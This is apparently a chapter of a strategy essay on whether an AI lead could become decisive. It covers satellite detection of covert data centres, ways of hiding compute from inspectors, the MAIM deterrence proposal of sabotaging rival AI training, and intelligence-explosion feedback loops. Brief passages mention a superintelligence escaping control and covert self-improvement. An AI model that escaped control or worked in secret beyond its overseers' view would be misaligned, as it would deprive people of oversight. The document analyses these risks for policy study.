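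Private researchers found the Chinese silo fields. In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial satellite images to report about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen. Work had begun roughly 15 months earlier. In July Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen at the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field, only about four months after work started there. A third field brought the total to around 300 silos. Everyone could now count them, but experts disagreed about how many China would fill, since it might leave most of them empty to confuse an attacker. Nobody tried to stop the construction, and by late 2025 the Pentagon thought more than 100 of the silos held missiles.

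The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of it operated behind an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some respected American scientists believed them. The West grasped the scale of the programme only in 1989, about 16 years after it began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's leading scientists, defected. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows dangerous bacteria looks much like one that grows harmless ones.

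These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because a project that nobody ever discovered can't appear in the table.

### Watching AI data centres

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI finds these sites through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. It recognises them by their cooling equipment, on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its public database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be between 30% and 79%.

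To estimate how much computing a building holds, Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans:

$$\text{power for computing} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two large fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with other evidence, the model's predictions were 77% to 118% of the reference value. The model can also fail badly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which was far too much.

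The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, and projects that this will rise to 141,000 in early 2028. A rival who trusted that projection would have more than a year to prepare for the larger site.

Outsiders also need satellite images because owners' announcements are unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public claims with images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis, and found that official timelines and permits did not always match what was on the ground. It reports that in 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted how much such images could reveal, because the number and type of chips inside are hard to work out from above. The images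 are good evidence of when a large building will be finished, but weaker evidence of what it will be able to do.

### Could a project stay hidden?

Most owners of the data centres in Epoch AI's database aren't trying to hide them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask what a government could find if owners were. They conclude that outsiders can detect most unconcealed sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test and missed all four below it. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do much better. If owners do conceal their sites, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think those at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

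Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They think a covert factory for leading-edge chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex.

Smugglers have already moved a lot of rare equipment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s reached China in violation of US export controls through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half went unnoticed, even though the United States was trying to stop the trade.

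A site may be easier to detect during construction than after it is finished. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a large underwater data centre could perhaps stay completely hidden once running, but that satellites would be much more likely to reveal it during construction or maintenance. An observer who misses the construction may therefore not get another chance to detect the site.

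Inspectors on the ground could look for smaller sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a covert network of about 130 small sites among some 235,000 places in the United States that could house such a site. It estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one site with 95% probability. By simple probability, reaching 95% takes about 5,400 inspections in total, or nearly two years at 3,000 a year. If the network needed only six months to do its work, inspectors would have about a 56% chance of finding any of it in that time. Those odds might deter a government that feared being caught, but they are poor for early warning.

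Power demand is also becoming a weaker clue, because chips are getting more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, computing that took 130 megawatts would take less than 10 megawatts five and a half years later.

Even a small hidden project might matter. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the team, reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI computing. The post still puts the risk that a covert project would overtake the agreement, or be on course to, at about 20%. It considers an open breakdown of the agreement more likely, at about 50% in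 the first ten years.

### Seeing without understanding

A data centre used to answer customers' questions looks the same from above as one used to design weapons, whereas the Chinese silos would have been hard to disguise as civilian buildings. Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site, let alone what for. A factory that makes household robots could later make military ones, or robots that build more factories. If companies everywhere are building as fast as they can for ordinary commercial reasons, a buildup aimed at dominance would not stand out.

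Inspectors can remove some of this doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres against their design documents, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants, to make sure there are no hidden rooms. But governments have to agree on how much doubt to accept. According to War on the Rocks, seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. By 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

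Governments might also see a buildup, understand it and welcome it. Robot factories would bring taxes, cheap goods and military strength, and as Binder told Forethought, competition makes restraint unstable. In that case, the decision time *C* could last until it was too late to respond. A government may also be slower to act on a foreign buildup if its own companies are selling the machines.

The stages before construction leave fewer signs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges AI research harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. A company that used AI to automate its research might get much more capable systems within months, while satellites would show only data centres that were already there. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* finds it plausible that the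 company would want to do this in secret. The same post notes that secrecy might fail, because foreign spies would probably find out and leaks become more likely as more people know.

Tiny or biological machines would be hardest to notice. The molecular replicators of the previous section could grow from one gram to one tonne in 20 doublings inside a single room. If each doubling took a day and others noticed only at one tonne, they would have another 20 days before the total reached a million tonnes. But these machines do not exist yet, and Binder's robots and solar farms would be easier to notice because they would need mines, power lines and a lot of land.

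### Fast watchers and slow factories

Defenders can use AI too. Each day it could compare every new satellite image of a country with shipping records and permits, and prepare plans for whatever it found. Some companies already sell simpler versions. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chinese firms were marketing AI tools that draw military intelligence from open data, though American officials and experts disagreed about how good the tools were.

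This would shorten detection and decision, but it would do less for a response that requires building something. Suppose AI cut detection and decision to one month each in the nine-month buildup described earlier. If the response still took nine months, it would come two months too late instead of twelve. To be in time, the defenders would have to respond within seven months, perhaps by using weapons they already had or by preparing spare factories in advance. The decision might also take longer than a month however good the analysis was, because a president or parliament would still have to trust it.

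Those trying to hide a buildup would have AI too. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons proliferation* models a contest in which AI steadily improves the technology for building nuclear weapons covertly, while detection improves only in steps. In the simulations, the range of activities that inspectors can't be sure of detecting grows. This depends partly on the assumption that detection improves in steps, and a government that kept investing in detection might avoid it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI will favor detection over concealment.

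### Deterrence that depends on being seen

Some strategists want to use the visibility of data centres to stop a bid for dominance early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence, because the system could either give the rival dominance or escape control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers.

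Under the proposal, a state first spies on its rival's AI projects. If one looks threatening, the state sabotages it covertly, for example by interfering with training so that the finished AI performs poorly. If that fails, the state launches a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power, and as a last resort it bombs the site. The prospect of these attacks should deter the rival from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services.

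A state could try to protect its project by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction. A data centre that would otherwise take 18 months would take four and a half to seven and a half years, and rivals could sabotage it at any point during that time. Building underground therefore increases *B* in the formula, which gives everyone else more warning.

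An attacker can bomb a data centre. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The strikes cut power and set off sprinklers, which caused water damage. But being able to hit some of an AI project's buildings isn't enough to deter it, because its owner may have copies of the model elsewhere and other computers to run it on.

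Critics of the proposal have focused on whether rivals could see enough. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that chips and data centres are poor guides to how close a project is to superintelligence, since a better algorithm could move it much closer without any new construction. A state might then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Analysts at RAND objected that threats of preventive attack could themselves cause a war. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the critics by relying on spies and inspectors as well as satellites. They also suggest, in what they call a speculative idea, that AI inspectors could one day check a rival's code without revealing its secrets.

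The buildup would also be harder to attack once the AI exists and the work has moved to industry. A large data centre is a single target, but mines, power stations and robot factories may cover a whole country and employ or feed its people. Striking them would mean a general war, so deterrence of this kind works best before the physical buildup starts, which is also when other countries can see the least evidence of it.

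False alarms are a serious danger for any plan that relies on striking early. In 1998 American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The two governments negotiated for months, and the United States promised a large amount of food aid. American inspectors visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels.

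## How much of a lead in thinking survives the wait?

Suppose two countries have industries of the same size, and each can start doubling its industry as soon as it has AI good enough to run the robots. One country starts six months before the other. If an industry takes a year to double, the leader's will be 1.4 times as large as the rival's when the rival starts. If doubling takes a month, it will be 64 times as large.

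More generally, let *L*₀ and *R*₀ be the sizes of the two industries at the outset, *h* the head start and *d* the doubling time. Once both are growing, the leader's industry is larger than the rival's by the factor

$$\frac{L}{R} = \frac{L_0}{R_0}\times 2^{h/d}$$

Time doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the ratio stays the same for as long as both industries grow at the same rate. For two countries that start out equal, it takes these values:

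| Doubling time | Three-month head start | Six-month head start | One-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| 1 year | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

Binder expects the first doubling to take about four years and the second about two. At that pace, a six-month head start would be worth at most 20%.

A leader with a small industry is in a much weaker position. If it has a tenth of its rival's industry, it needs 3.3 doublings to match a rival that isn't growing, which takes more than three years at one doubling a year. If the rival starts growing at the same rate six months after the leader, the leader stays at 14% of the rival's size. To overtake the rival, it would need a head start of more than 3.3 doubling times.

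China's manufacturers produce roughly 1.7 times as much as America's by value. If manufacturing doubled every year in both countries and America had a six-month head start, its output would still be only about four fifths of China's. MacAskill and Davidson discuss on Forethought's podcast whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the industrial one.

The head start *h* is the time between the day the leader starts building and the day the rival does. It can differ a lot from the gap between their best AI models. A rival whose AI is a little worse, but good enough to run a factory, could start on the same day as the leader. A leader whose AI is six months ahead also loses its head start if its parliament debates robot factories for six months before building can begin.

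### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody interferes. A rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or bomb its factories, as the proponents of MAIM expect.

Theft can also shorten a lead. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, says AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving itself. But thieves who copied the model would not get the factories. If they stole it two months after the leader began building, the leader would keep a two-month head start. That would give it 12% more factory capacity if capacity doubled every year, or four times as much if it doubled every month.

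Trade could help a small leader escape the 14% trap. The leader could sell AI services abroad and buy machines with the money, so its industry would grow faster than it could by copying itself. But its customers would gain too, and some of them might be rivals.

The model also counts factories but not the quality of what they make. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of battle in which a force's strength is the quality of its weapons times the square of their number. By that rule, a country whose weapons are twice as good can match a rival with 1.41 times as many. If it had only a tenth as many weapons as its rival, they would need to be 100 times as good. Real battles often depart from the rule, but it suggests how a lead in thinking could matter, through better weapons, even if the leader had no more factories than its rival.

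Forethought's podcast suggests that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably reflects how long economies have recently taken to double, which is about 30 years. By the same reasoning, the 1.41-fold advantage in the table would be worth 15 years. This conversion from GDP to years works only if the leader grew by inventing better technology. In Binder's basic calculation, an economy doubles by building more of the plants it already has, so a country could have twice as many tank factories without having better tanks.

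### How long leads in AI last now

The best available measure of a lead in AI is how long *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, take to match the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a combined index of tests and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were two to six months behind when they came out.

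Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is longer in some fields, such as hacking, where Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had put it at four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

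Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, which allows a check on the formula above. The task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and open models were 4.4 months behind. By the formula, closed models should complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can, which is the ratio Mozilla reports. The task length for open models doubled every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in less than a year if both trends continued. But the lag did not shrink between Epoch AI's two general estimates, which is a reason to doubt that open models will keep gaining.

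The leading companies' models are closer in capability to one another than to the best open models. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another on its capability index. The best open models trailed by an average of eight points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures could understate the real lead because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company automating its own research would have good reason to keep its best model private, and it might also publish and sell less. Davidson points out that OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its results improved with more computing, and that rivals can train models on the outputs of any model they can buy access to. The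 lag of three or four months is therefore a lag behind companies that sell their work.

If all of a 93-day lead became a head start in building, the leader's industry would be 19% larger with industry doubling every year, and about eight times as large with it doubling every month.

### Does the leader keep getting smarter while it builds?

The comparison so far has assumed that both industries grow at the same rate. If better thinking lets the leader build faster, its advantage keeps widening. Suppose the leader's industry doubles every ten months and the rival's every twelve. The ratio of the leader's industry to the rival's then doubles every five years, so after two and a half years the faster growth has added as much to the leader's advantage as a six-month head start would. If the leader's industry doubles every six months instead, the ratio doubles every year.

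Forethought identifies three feedback loops through which AI could keep improving AI. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms, which produce better AI that writes even better algorithms. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives Forethought's very rough estimates. *Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it.

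| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | About a million times |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy collected on Earth |

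Progress accelerates if doubling the effort put into a loop more than doubles its output. For software, Forethought's central estimate is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of thinking, but the range is 0.4 to 3.6. The chip production loop is slow but more likely to accelerate, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. All these odds exclude the effects of regulation and war.

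In the four years that Binder's planner needs to double the energy supply, a company could train 16 successive generations of AI. The leader's thinking could therefore change a great deal while its industry was still installing turbines. The later generations would help the leader most if they found faster ways to build, and least if they only improved the plans for plants already under construction.

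The loops also favour different countries. Forethought expects a software-only explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms. An explosion that also relied on better chip technology would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed new chip factories as well might favour China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

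In one scenario Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves about a thousandfold very quickly and then slows down, after which the chip loops drive progress at their own pace. Followers could reach the same plateau a few months later, while the leader was still building its first new factories, so they would begin the industrial race almost level with the leader.

### AI research waits on chips too

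The software loop needs no new factories, but it needs computers to run experiments. Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI and now runs an industrial start-up, thinks this need will prevent runaway progress. In a podcast interview summarised by Internetua's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), he says that even in 2024 the main constraint on OpenAI was a shortage of processors and of ways to house and connect them, rather than a shortage of researchers. He therefore disagrees with the Silicon Valley view, based on reasoning similar to Amdahl's law, that automating 99% of an AI researcher's work would make progress a hundred times as fast.

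He estimates that AI companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could get from their processors. Fully automated research might raise that to 90%, a gain of about 2.6 times. This would be a large jump, comparable to the one from GPT-4o to the reasoning model o3, but it could happen only once. After that, even an AI that could design a shell of solar collectors around the Sun would have to clear a site with bulldozers before it could build the first bulldozer factory.

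McGrew's calculation assumes that the best possible use of a processor stays the same. If AI finds algorithms that need a tenth of the computing, the same processors can run ten times as many experiments of the same kind, and the 100% mark rises. The software loop consists of such gains, and it is an open question whether they come faster than new ideas become harder to find.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam concludes from current data that the software loop, in which AI improves AI software, would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Forethought's central estimate puts the loop slightly above the strength it needs, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least six if they measure the same thing. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated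 it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the disagreement as a single number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability raises the productivity of AI research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing and training, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If 𝓡 is above 1, each gain produces a larger one in the next cycle, so if one of two otherwise identical laboratories has a small lead in capability, that lead widens. If 𝓡 is below 1, the lead narrows.

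Even with 𝓡 above 1, the length of the cycle limits how quickly a gain can grow. However fast the research goes, the growth rate can't exceed ln 𝓡/*τ*, where *τ* is the time before an improved model starts to improve research. Burtsev assumes *τ* is half a year, so if 𝓡 is 2, a gain can double at most every six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the cycle time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

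Burtsev also models what happens when there aren't enough chips and power to run the AI that researchers know how to make. He calls the ratio of available computing to what human-level AI requires the *physical headroom*. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and the available computing grows by a quarter a year. In the software scenario he uses, the step from one to the other takes about 12 years if computing is no obstacle:

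- With a headroom of 8, computing stays ahead of the software and nothing is delayed.
- With a headroom of 2, computing runs short along the way, and by his formulas the step takes nearly 16 years.
- With a headroom of 0.75, even human-level AI arrives more than a year late.

These numbers are illustrative, and computing has recently grown much faster than Burtsev assumes. If the stock of Nvidia processors keeps doubling every ten months, a headroom of 2 would cause no delay in the 12-year scenario. But in another of Burtsev's scenarios, software alone would take AI from human level to superintelligence in five months. Even with a headroom of 8 and processors doubling every ten months, that step would take about three years. A chip shortage therefore matters most if the software explosion is fast, which is also when the explosion would benefit the leader most.

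### Ideas or experiments?

Patel takes the opposite view from McGrew. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because models that could barely handle high-school math competitions in 2024 had solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026.

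The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful new questions in mathematics. Patel answers that AI research hardly needs them. Mathematicians want to understand, but an AI company only wants to know which recipe trains a better model, which it can learn by experiment. He adds that a researcher he knows can explain how somebody could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. If many such ideas are still undiscovered, a tireless AI could find them with the chips companies already have.

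As with CRISPR, hindsight makes the transformer look easier to find than it was. Patel has better evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. The effect is large but smaller than McGrew's one-off jump of 2.6 times, so it doesn't show whether Patel or McGrew is right.

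*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) predicts that automated research will produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. A follower three months behind would then be a year and a half behind at today's pace of progress.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate Patel hosted on 27 November, separates the two assumptions more cleanly. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, said that he and Daniel Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can improve itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies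 will fully automate AI research in 2027, and expects AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly after that.

Patel paid for a study that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and it found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement came from filtering text more cleverly and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without physical work. That weakens the case for a data shortage in reading and writing. It is less relevant to robots, which also need to learn things like how a real gearbox feels when it is wearing out.

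If Erdil is right, leaders would need a steady supply of new chips and real-world data to stay ahead, and a rival that could buy or make them would stay close behind. If Kokotajlo is right, a lead of a few months could become very large before anyone built a new plant.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Even a country that attacks nobody could gain a decisive strategic advantage by growing until the rest of the world hardly mattered. Tom Davidson makes the case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He assumes that once AI and robots can do all work, bigger economies grow faster, because more output buys more workers and more research. In his simplest model, output follows

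$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* is a constant. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the others, trading with one another, have 40%. By the time the leader has grown tenfold, the others have grown only 2.5-fold, and the leader's share is 86%. When it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98%. Under the first model in this section, its share would have stayed at 60% throughout.

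The United States has only about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a larger trading bloc and outgrow it. Davidson replies that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. But Britain's rise took generations, and others had time to copy its machines. The US and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so Davidson thinks a bloc is more likely than a single country to outgrow the rest of the world.

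No country can make everything it needs, and Davidson imagines that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still be ahead. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover from the drop in about 19 months.

Davidson finds another objection more convincing: followers can copy, which is much easier than inventing. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its own companies would lose a lot of revenue. Davidson concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would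 make one.

Kokotajlo expects copying to help followers less. In his 2019 post on slow takeoffs, he argued that leaks and spying move at human speed even if the leader's progress doesn't. If the leader is advancing a hundred times as fast as usual and engineers need a year to take apart its new machine and work out how to build it, their design will be a hundred years of ordinary progress behind. The two differ over what AI the followers have. German engineers can copy about as fast as the leader invents if they can hire AI nearly as good as the leader's, but not if the leader keeps its best AI to itself.

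Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it has $1 trillion of factories and machines and keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine months. If this stock doubles every month, the company ends up with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everybody else has. If it doubles once a year, the company ends up with $1.7 trillion. Davidson originally did not expect monthly doubling soon after human-level AI, but later added that it was more plausible after a software explosion.

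An economy that grows this fast eventually runs out of land or other resources, and then followers can catch up. Davidson thinks a leader might avoid being caught by claiming energy and materials in space while still ahead. If countries could claim these only in proportion to their share of the world economy, doing so would make an existing lead permanent but would not create one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that events will move this fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations take decades to put a powerful general technology to full use, however quickly its inventors improve it. Factory owners had electric motors for about forty years before they gained much from them, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. On this view, a lead of a few months in AI is worth little,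 and a country slower to invent but quicker to adopt could overtake the inventor.

Davidson assumes that AI will do the work of the organisations that now take so long to change, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will stay in charge of them. The history that Narayanan and Kapoor cite applies well to a leader that must persuade existing firms, hospitals and armies to use its AI. It applies less well to a leader that builds new robot factories on empty land, because those have no old layout to rearrange or workers to retrain.
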